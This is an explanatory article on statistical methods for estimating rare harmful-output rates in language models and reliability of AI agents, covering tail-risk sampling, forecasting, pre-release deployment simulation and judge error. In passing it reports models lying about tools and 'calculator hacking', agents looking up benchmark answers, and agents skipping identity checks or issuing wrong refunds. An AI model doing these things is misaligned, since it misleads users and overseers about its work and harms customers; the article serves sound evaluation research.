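If each sample fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 500 clean samples the limit is about 0.6%. The 3 is specific to 95% confidence, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

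Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends also asking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. For a language model, thoroughness depends on the judge. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, the limit after 500 clean samples rises from 0.6% to 1%. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but the limits are much higher. If the 500 samples cover 50 subjects equally, each subject has only ten clean samples, so its upper limit is 26%.

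The limit applies only to what the evaluator sampled. If all 500 samples came from one prompt, it applies to that prompt. If they came from 500 randomly chosen prompts, it applies to the average over the population of prompts, and a few prompts in that population could still fail every time.

Small probabilities of harmful output matter because companies run these models on a very large number of queries. The table's figures depend on the assumption that each of a million queries is as risky as those in the test.

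| Upper limit on failure probability | Clean samples needed | Expected failures per million queries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 500 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 1 |

An expected count of one doesn't guarantee a failure. The chance of at least one is about 63%.

### Ten thousand samples per prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for rare failures by sampling many responses to the same requests. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, and added no text meant to get around safety training. They sent each request to five open-weight models, once at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A judge model scored each output from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

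| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy output | Prompts with at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the second row, 1.6% is the share of prompts (5 of 313) for which one particular output was harmful, and 74.0% is the share for which at least one of 10,000 random outputs was harmful. The latter share would keep growing with more samples. Neither number is the chance that a user who sends one of these requests gets a harmful answer, so the row doesn't show a failure rate rising from 1.6% to 74.0%. If every prompt had a failure probability of 0.0135% per output, about 74% of them would fail at least once in 10,000 samples, but a user would get a harmful answer only about once in 7,400 attempts. The real probabilities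 vary a lot between prompts, so we can't calculate their average from the table alone.

The right-hand column is also very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe prompts would appear to fail at least once.

### Importance sampling

Estimating the probability of a rare failure by brute force takes many samples. This experiment used more than three million per model, and even 10,000 give only a rough estimate. If ten of those 10,000 are harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

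Importance sampling needs fewer samples. The evaluator draws them from a second model, called the proposal, which produces harmful outputs more often, and then corrects for having used the wrong model. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the model under test gives to a text $x$, let $Q(x)$ be the proposal's probability for the same text, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 if not. With $k$ samples from the proposal, the estimated failure probability is

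$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose that there are only two possible harmful answers. The tested model gives them with probabilities of 0.00008 and 0.00002, and the proposal gives each with probability 0.1. In 500 samples from the proposal, each answer appears about 50 times, with weights of 0.0008 and 0.0002. The estimate is

$$\frac{50\times 0.0008+50\times 0.0002}{500}=0.0001$$

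which is correct. Five hundred samples from the tested model itself would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

The estimate is right on average for any proposal that can produce every harmful text that the tested model can, but a poor proposal makes it unreliable. For example, the tested model might also give a third harmful answer with a probability of 0.0001, which the proposal gives with a probability of only 0.00001. The true failure probability would then be 0.0002. In 99.5% of experiments with 500 samples, the third answer never appears and the estimate is about half of what it should be. In the rest, the answer's weight of 10 makes the estimate roughly 100 times too high. An evaluator with a poor proposal will therefore usually underestimate the risk, and may not be able to tell from the samples.

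Angell and colleagues found that their estimates generally agreed with the brute-force counts at 1,000 samples per prompt. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and they could estimate probabilities of around 0.01% with 500 samples. The method also worked for hallucination and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The reduction in samples was largest where failures were rarest.

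This comparison left out prompts with no harmful outputs in the brute-force run, so it doesn't cover the smallest estimates. For one prompt, the estimate for Phi-4 was $5\times10^{-12}$. At that rate, brute-force sampling would produce an average of one harmful output per about 200 billion samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single-turn requests to models that don't reason before answering.

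Because the estimates take less computation, the researchers could test how much wording affects the probability of failure. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. For Llama 3.1 8B, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure probability of about one in eight million. The riskiest of its 25 rewordings had a failure probability of 28%. Even a very precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be of little use in predicting what happens when a user asks the same thing in different words.

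Estimates for many prompts are more useful. If a fraction $F(\tau)$ of prompts have failure probabilities of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

If one prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10%, for example, a batch of 1,000 new prompts will include at least one such prompt 63% of the time. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the rewordings and predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, and prompts about new subjects would be a harder test.

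### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test of 1,000 prompts contains little direct information about the riskiest prompt in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to predict it from the trend among the riskiest prompts in the test. Let $p_n$ be the failure probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Their method assumes that for large $n$,

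$$-\log(-\log p_n)=c+d\log n$$

The evaluator estimates $c$ and $d$ by fitting a straight line to the ten prompts with the highest failure probabilities, then extends the line. In the forecast, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the failure probability by the same factor. For example, if $p_{100}$ is $10^{-6}$ and $p_{1{,}000}$ is $10^{-4}$, the exponent is multiplied by two-thirds at each further tenfold increase.

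| Number of prompts ($n$) | Failure probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ (0.0001%) | Test |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ (0.01%) | Test |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$ (0.2%) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$ (1.7%) | Forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, implies a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how language models' losses fall during training, so the argument for it is more suggestive than conclusive.

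The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. In most experiments, a "failure" meant that the model produced one specific sentence, because the researchers could compute that sentence's probability without sampling. They forecast three quantities from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the results with those of a simpler method. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the scores $-\log(-\log p)$ of all the prompts in the test. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

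| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a given failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure when each prompt is sampled once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The probability of at least one harmful output across many prompts can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts are each sampled once, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, this probability is about 63%.

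Forecasts of the highest failure probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. The 72% figure makes the forecasts look more accurate than their average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude does. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For safety purposes, it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it, and the Gumbel method underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

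In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In some cases, no prompt in the test failed more than half the time, but some prompt in the larger set did. The method predicted that such a prompt would appear in 75% of these cases.

The forecasts depend on only ten data points and have no uncertainty estimates. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source. Real users change their prompts as they learn what works, and Jones and colleagues didn't test that.

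### Scoring forecasts of rare failures

Being within a factor of ten is a useful measure of accuracy, but it can't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. To check this, the evaluator needs forecasts of a yes-or-no event, such as "this prompt will produce at least one harmful output in the next 10,000 samples". An estimated failure probability $p$ converts into a forecast of $1-(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which is 63% for a prompt with $p=0.01\%$ and 10% for one with $p=0.001\%$. With several hundred prompts, the evaluator can draw a reliability diagram and see whether about 63% of the prompts with a 63% forecast produce a harmful output. The number of samples should be large enough that the forecasts aren't all close to zero.

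The Brier score is a poor choice for the raw probabilities. If a model fails once in 10,000 samples, an evaluator who forecasts zero has an expected Brier score only $10^{-8}$ worse than one who forecasts the correct rate. The logarithmic score, also proper, is more sensitive. If $K$ of $N$ outputs are failures, a forecast of $p$ scores

$$-\big[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

and lower is better. A forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty as soon as one failure occurs.

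The logarithmic score can penalize a forecast that is too high more than one that is too low, while a safety team might want the opposite. Suppose the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 outputs, and the evaluator checks 100,000 outputs. On average, a forecast of 1 per 100,000 scores about 14 points worse than the correct forecast, and a forecast of 100 per 100,000 scores about 67 points worse. Both forecasts are wrong by a factor of ten, but the low one is more dangerous. The evaluator should therefore also report how often and by how much the forecasts were too low.

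### The forecaster's dilemma

Asking who predicted a disaster is a bad way to choose a forecaster, because it favors people who overpredict disasters. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 1% chance of producing a harmful output, and ten do. One evaluator forecast 1% for every prompt and another forecast 90%. Judged only on the ten harmful outputs, the second evaluator looks better, even though the first gave the correct probability for every prompt.

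| Forecast for every prompt | Brier score, all 1,000 prompts | Brier score, the ten that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Anyone who reviews only the ten failures will conclude that the second evaluator is far better. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) names this problem. Forecasters who are judged only after catastrophes do best by always predicting one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that they face no penalty for exaggerating as long as nobody checks their false alarms. Warning too little is also risky. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. They were later acquitted.

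Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases to show that the problem also affects forecasts of whole distributions. An ideal forecaster knew everything that was predictable about each case, and an "extremist" gave the same forecasts shifted upward by 2.5 standard deviations of the observations. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster had a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. On the largest 5% of observations, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. This happened only when the outcome was hard to predict, because a forecaster who can predict an extreme event doesn't need to exaggerate.

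Selecting cases by outcome makes any proper score improper. If only outcomes above some threshold count, a forecaster does best by reporting the distribution that would apply if the outcome were already known to exceed it. Evaluators can avoid this problem by selecting cases by forecast instead. For example, they can take every prompt with a forecast above 10%, count how many produce harmful outputs, and do the same for the prompts with low forecasts.

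For numerical outcomes, such as the number of harmful outputs per day, the evaluator can use the threshold-weighted CRPS:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz$$

The weight $w(z)$ emphasizes high thresholds, but the score still includes every case, even those in which nothing extreme happened. In the simulation, with weight only on thresholds in the top 5%, the ideal forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. The weighted score isn't necessarily better than the ordinary CRPS at showing which of two forecasts is right, and it had no advantage in most of the tests by Lerch and colleagues.

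### Forecasts checked against deployment

OpenAI has published the most direct test of such forecasts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer and had the new model write a replacement. A judge model then counted failures in 20 categories. After the release, the researchers applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, these are some of the results, in failures per 100,000 answers:

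| Category | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often behaviors would occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models. The forecast for "calculator hacking", which means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved, and expect to be able to fix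 many of them.

Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and tests in advance. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. Their main comparison was between the simulation and a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation had a better logarithmic score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). They also compared it with forecasts based on OpenAI's usual test prompts, which the company collects because they made earlier models misbehave. The simulation scored better than these forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error after seeing the outcomes.

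Williams and colleagues put more weight on the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation beat the naive forecast of no change in 8 of 11. This selection has the same flaw as the forecaster's dilemma because it picks cases by outcome. The naive forecast is bound to do badly on cases picked for having changed. If categories are instead selected by forecast, keeping those where the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5, the paper's published figures put the simulation ahead in only four of eight.

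There is not yet evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better than a naive forecast of no change, at least for successive models as similar as these. But it can find new kinds of failure, which the naive forecast can't. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers established afterwards that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release, though this is only one example.

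According to OpenAI, simulations cannot forecast the frequency of failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 messages would contain no failures 37% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as in importance sampling. Published checks of these forecasts go no further than GPT-5.4. OpenAI has reported a simulation for its newer model GPT-6 Astra, but a comparison with what happened after release is hard to find.

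Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. In six categories connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in many steps, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little agentic work.

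## Agents that repeat the same task

An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Each run is one sample, but it contains a sequence of actions as well as a result. Two runs of the same task can therefore end differently, or reach the same result by different steps.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured both kinds of variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

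### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and deals with a simulated customer, and it succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Agents could sometimes look up GAIA's answers. Before the final tests, the researchers removed the answers from a file that agents could open and blocked common websites that host copies, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

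Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could. Reasoning models don't allow this and ran at their default settings, so their consistency scores are not strictly comparable with those of the other models. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data format or made tools fail.

| Dimension | What the scores measure |
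|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs match in outcome, types of action, order of actions, and resources such as cost and time |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

All twelve scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The predictability scores use the confidence, from 0 to 100, that each model reported after finishing a task. The calibration score is 1 minus the expected calibration error, and the Brier score is likewise reported as 1 minus its usual value. Discrimination is the AUROC for using the reported confidence to distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

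Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and the reversed Brier score. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. The safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, where a severe violation counts as 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs and none in the rest scores 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, those violations would lower it by only 0.0025.

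Reporting safety separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety on τ-bench, although it broke a rule in about 6% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6 (medium is 0.5 and high is 1). GPT-5.2 scored 0.97, so safety didn't improve from one model to the other, even though accuracy rose from 60% to 80%. Across all the models, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

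### Did reliability keep up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The table compares older and newer models from two companies. The Gemini scores come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. The GPT scores on GAIA come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and those on τ-bench come from its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

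| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 60% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 80% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.2 | 33% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
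| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Accuracy rose much more than reliability in every pair, but the two scales are hard to compare. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, while their reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails most tasks can still score well on robustness, for example, because robustness measures only how much accuracy drops when conditions change.

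A fairer comparison is how much of the gap to a perfect score each new model closed. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 closed 48% of GPT-5.2's gap in accuracy and 42% of its gap in reliability, so reliability improved almost as much as accuracy. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro closed half of its predecessor's gap in accuracy but only 18% of the gap in reliability, and Claude Opus 4.7 was no more reliable than its predecessor. The researchers' conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy is therefore better supported on GAIA. They suggest that consistent behavior may be easier on τ-bench because its tasks are more structured. The τ-bench results are imprecise, though, because they come from only 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5's accuracy there has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

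Tool failures and new data formats did little harm to most models. Rewording the instructions did more harm, and the amount varied by model.

Calibration clearly improved in recent models and was generally strongest in the Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell from 0.80 for GPT-5.2 to 0.76 for GPT-5.5.

An agent can have a high predictability score despite weak discrimination, because the score also depends on accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 0.80 on GAIA, but discrimination was 0.76 for GPT-5.5 and 0.57 for Gemini. Gemini was right 79% of the time, so stating 79% confidence after every run would have scored about 0.84, more than the 0.80 it actually scored. The same strategy would have given GPT-5.5 about 0.77, so its stated confidences did contain useful information about individual runs.

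### The formula for outcome consistency

If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, its outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

With five runs, a task scores 1 if they all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Since $(2p-1)^2=1-4p(1-p)$, the formula rescales the variance within prompts.

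An agent that always fails has $p=0$ and gets a perfect score, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure consistency separately from ability. A company can block the tasks that an agent always fails, as with the hypothetical model A. But outcome consistency means little without accuracy. On GAIA, the least accurate agent answered 13% of questions correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 79% correctly, yet both had an outcome consistency of 0.84.

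Consistency is also not fully separate from ability. If an agent's average success probability is $a$, its true consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$, and it equals that minimum when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task. The minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.64 at either 10% or 90%, so an agent whose accuracy fell from 50% to 10% could become more consistent by failing more. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

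The formula also overstates consistency when there are few runs. The observed success rate $\hat p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)/K$ over $K$ runs, and squaring it adds four times that variance to the expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2\hat p-1)^2\big]=(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

A task that succeeds half the time should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 after five runs and 0.05 after 20. The score is unbiased for a task that always succeeds or always fails.

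As with the fair CRPS, the remedy is to compare only different runs. If every task has $K$ runs, the corrected score is

$$C_{\text{fair}}=\frac{KC-1}{K-1}$$

The corrected score also equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs of runs that had different outcomes. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on GAIA falls from 0.60 to 0.50, which means that about 25% of pairs of runs on the same question had different outcomes. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score falls from 0.84 to 0.80, which means that about 10% did. The correction doesn't change the ranking of agents with equal numbers of runs. It matters when comparing studies with different numbers of runs per task, because an agent with a true consistency of 0.5 would have an average uncorrected score of 0.60 with five runs and about 0.53 with 20.

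The Princeton researchers defend the uncorrected formula by saying it describes the runs they observed and doesn't estimate a wider population. That is a legitimate aim, but a company deciding whether to deploy an agent wants to know about future runs.

This formula replaced an earlier one that had a more serious flaw and still appears in Princeton's *Methodology*. The earlier formula divided an unbiased estimate of the variance by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, calculated from the same runs, and subtracted the result from 1. Unless all the runs agreed, that ratio was always $K/(K-1)$, so the score was negative and the software set it to 0. A task with four successes in five runs therefore got the same score as a task with three. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it before final publication.

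### Confidence in one run or in many

Rabanser and colleagues asked each model for its confidence after a run, with the full record available, and compared that confidence with the run's outcome. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call this response calibration. They propose an alternative, capability calibration, which compares confidence with the model's expected accuracy on a question, meaning the probability that a new sample will be correct.

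Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples, and one of its answers contains an obvious arithmetic mistake. We should be 60% confident that the model will answer correctly on a new attempt, but almost certain that this answer is wrong. Someone deciding whether to accept an agent's finished work needs a forecast for that run, while a company deciding which tasks to give the agent, or how many attempts to pay for, needs the success rate over many runs.

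If $s_i$ is the stated confidence for question $i$ and $\mu_i$ is the expected accuracy, the Brier score for capability calibration is the average of $(s_i-\mu_i)^2$. Yang and colleagues prove that

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(s_i-\mu_i)^2}_{\text{capability}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mathbb{E}(s_i-c_i)^2}_{\text{single responses}}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if a sampled response is correct and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who states 60% for the example question has an expected score of 0.24 against single responses, all of it from the model's own randomness, and 0 against the expected accuracy.

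The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so if forecasters have to state their confidence before seeing a response, both scores rank them in the same order on average. A test with one sample per question can therefore still show who is better, though extra samples make the comparison less noisy. The best forecasts for the two targets differ only when the forecaster can see the response first.

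Expected accuracy is defined over infinitely many samples, so an evaluator can only estimate it. With a reference of 100 samples per question, the estimate's standard error is at most 5 percentage points, and its noise adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. With five runs, as in the agent tests, those limits rise to 22 points and 0.05. Five runs are too few to show whether an agent should have been 50% or 70% confident that it could do a particular task.

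Yang and colleagues tested how well different confidence estimates predict whether at least one of $k$ samples will be correct, which has probability $1-(1-\mu)^k$. One method used the result of a single response, so its forecast was always 0 or 1. Another used a probe, a small model trained to estimate expected accuracy from the language model's activations. The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

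| Model | One attempt: single response | One attempt: probe | 64 attempts: single response | 64 attempts: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.154 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.003 |

The single response did much worse at 64 attempts because a model that fails once may still succeed in one of many tries. If a model solves a problem in 10% of samples, the single response is usually wrong and the forecast is 0, but the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 99.9%. Forecasts based on the measured expected accuracy had almost no error because the formula requires that quantity.

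This comparison is a little unfair to response calibration. Yang and colleagues treat the 0 or 1 as perfect response-level confidence, which it is for that response, but nobody has to use it to forecast new samples. The results mainly show that a forecast made for one event can be a very poor forecast of another.

The researchers also used confidence to divide a fixed number of attempts among questions. If a model's expected accuracy on a question is $\mu$, planning one more attempt after $k$ others raises the chance of solving it by $\mu(1-\mu)^k$. With an easy question at $\mu=0.9$ and a harder one at $\mu=0.3$, the first attempt should go to the easy question and the next two to the harder one, for gains of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.21. A second attempt at the easy question would add only 0.09. Allocating attempts by measured expected accuracy gave the best results, but using the probe or the model's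 stated confidence also beat equal allocation for various total numbers of attempts.

For an agent that takes real actions, one success in several attempts may not be good enough. If a customer service agent handles a type of request correctly 80% of the time, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five independent attempts, but the chance that it handles all five correctly is 33%.

### Different actions, same result

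Rabanser and colleagues used two scores to compare the actions in repeated runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, ignoring the order. The second counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1.

Suppose one run looks up the customer, looks up the booking, searches for flights and changes the booking. Another searches for flights first, then does the rest in the same order. The types of action match perfectly, so the first score is 1. Moving the search takes one deletion and one addition, so the second score is $1-2/4=0.5$.

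On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for types of action and 0.53 for sequences. On τ-bench, it scored 0.88 and 0.82. Other models had similar gaps, and the researchers conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary the order. However, differences in run length could also cause the gaps, because they lower the sequence score. For example, if one run consists of 10 searches and another of 20, the types match perfectly and the order can't differ, but the sequence score is still 0.5.

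An agent that knows several ways to do a task may cope better when one of them fails, so variation in its actions isn't necessarily a fault. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users leave these scores out. But differences in the actions can matter even when the result is the same. In their example, an agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking number. The caller was the real customer, so no harm followed, but a fraudster could exploit the same gap.

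A single confidence score can't show both whether an agent got the right result and whether it followed the right process. Suppose an agent makes the right change in 90% of runs, but skips the identity check in a third of those. A confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated for the final state of the database, but only 60% of runs include both the right change and the check. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose that evaluators judge the soundness of the process separately from the accuracy of the outcome, and count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. The agent or evaluator could forecast 60% for a correct change with the check, 30% for a correct change without it and 10% for a wrong result. The Brier score for several categories can then evaluate all three probabilities together.

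The right confidence can also change during a run. If an agent uses a method that works 95% of the time in half its runs and one that works 55% of the time in the other half, its chance of success at the start of a run is 75%. Once it has chosen a method, the right forecast for that run is either 95% or 55%, although 75% is still right for the task as a whole.

The action scores don't fill this gap, because they treat every action as equally important. If one run has ten actions and another is identical except that it skips the identity check, their sequence score is 0.9, higher than the 0.5 for the harmless change of order in the booking example. To find the skipped check, an evaluator has to look for that action specifically.

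## Automated judges and errors in the observation

The judge that reads the record of a run to determine whether an agent skipped an identity check is usually another language model. Its label serves as the observation, as the measured temperature does in weather verification. Both can be wrong, and meteorologists have worked out how errors in the observation distort verification and how to allow for them.

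### Noise in weather observations

Suppose an ensemble is calibrated, so its members and the true temperature vary around the same center with variance $\sigma^2$. If the instrument adds its own random error with variance $\omega^2$, the measured temperature has variance $\sigma^2+\omega^2$, so the ensemble looks underdispersed even though it is calibrated. For example, when the instrument's errors are as large as the ensemble's spread and everything is normally distributed, about 13% of measurements fall outside the range of a 51-member ensemble, instead of the expected 4%.

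In *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002) at ECMWF used a simple chaotic system to show that observation errors can make an ensemble with the right spread appear to have too little. They simulated 60,000 forecasts from an ensemble with the right spread, and its rank histogram was flat. When they added small random errors to the observations, the histogram became strongly U-shaped, almost the same as that of an ensemble that started with a quarter of the right spread and was compared with perfect observations.

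They corrected for this by adding random noise, with the same standard deviation as the observation error, to each ensemble member before ranking. This made the histogram flat again. They then applied the method to ECMWF's wave height forecasts, using measurements from buoys and platforms. In the three-day forecasts, more than 25% of the measurements fell outside the ensemble. After they added noise of 12% of the wave height, their estimate of the measurement error, the share fell below 10%. The ensemble still had too little spread, but the shortfall was much smaller than it had appeared without the noise.

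The remedy needs a good estimate of the observation error. When Saetra and colleagues added noise to an underdispersed ensemble even though the observations were perfect, the noise hid part of the underdispersion.

### Yes-or-no labels

A judge's label, like a report of a tornado or of ice on an aircraft, is either right or wrong. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* (Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert, 2005) uses expert opinion or other high-quality data to estimate how often such reports are wrong, and includes those error rates in the test of the forecast.

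Two error rates describe a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of real events that it flags, and its false positive rate $f$ is the share of non-events that it flags. If an event has probability $p$, the judge reports it with probability

$$f+(s-f)\,p$$

Suppose the event is a correct answer, and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident will appear to be right only 86% of the time. At 50% confidence, it will still appear to be right 50% of the time. The reliability diagram therefore shows overconfidence that comes entirely from the judge, much as noisy buoys make an ensemble look too narrow.

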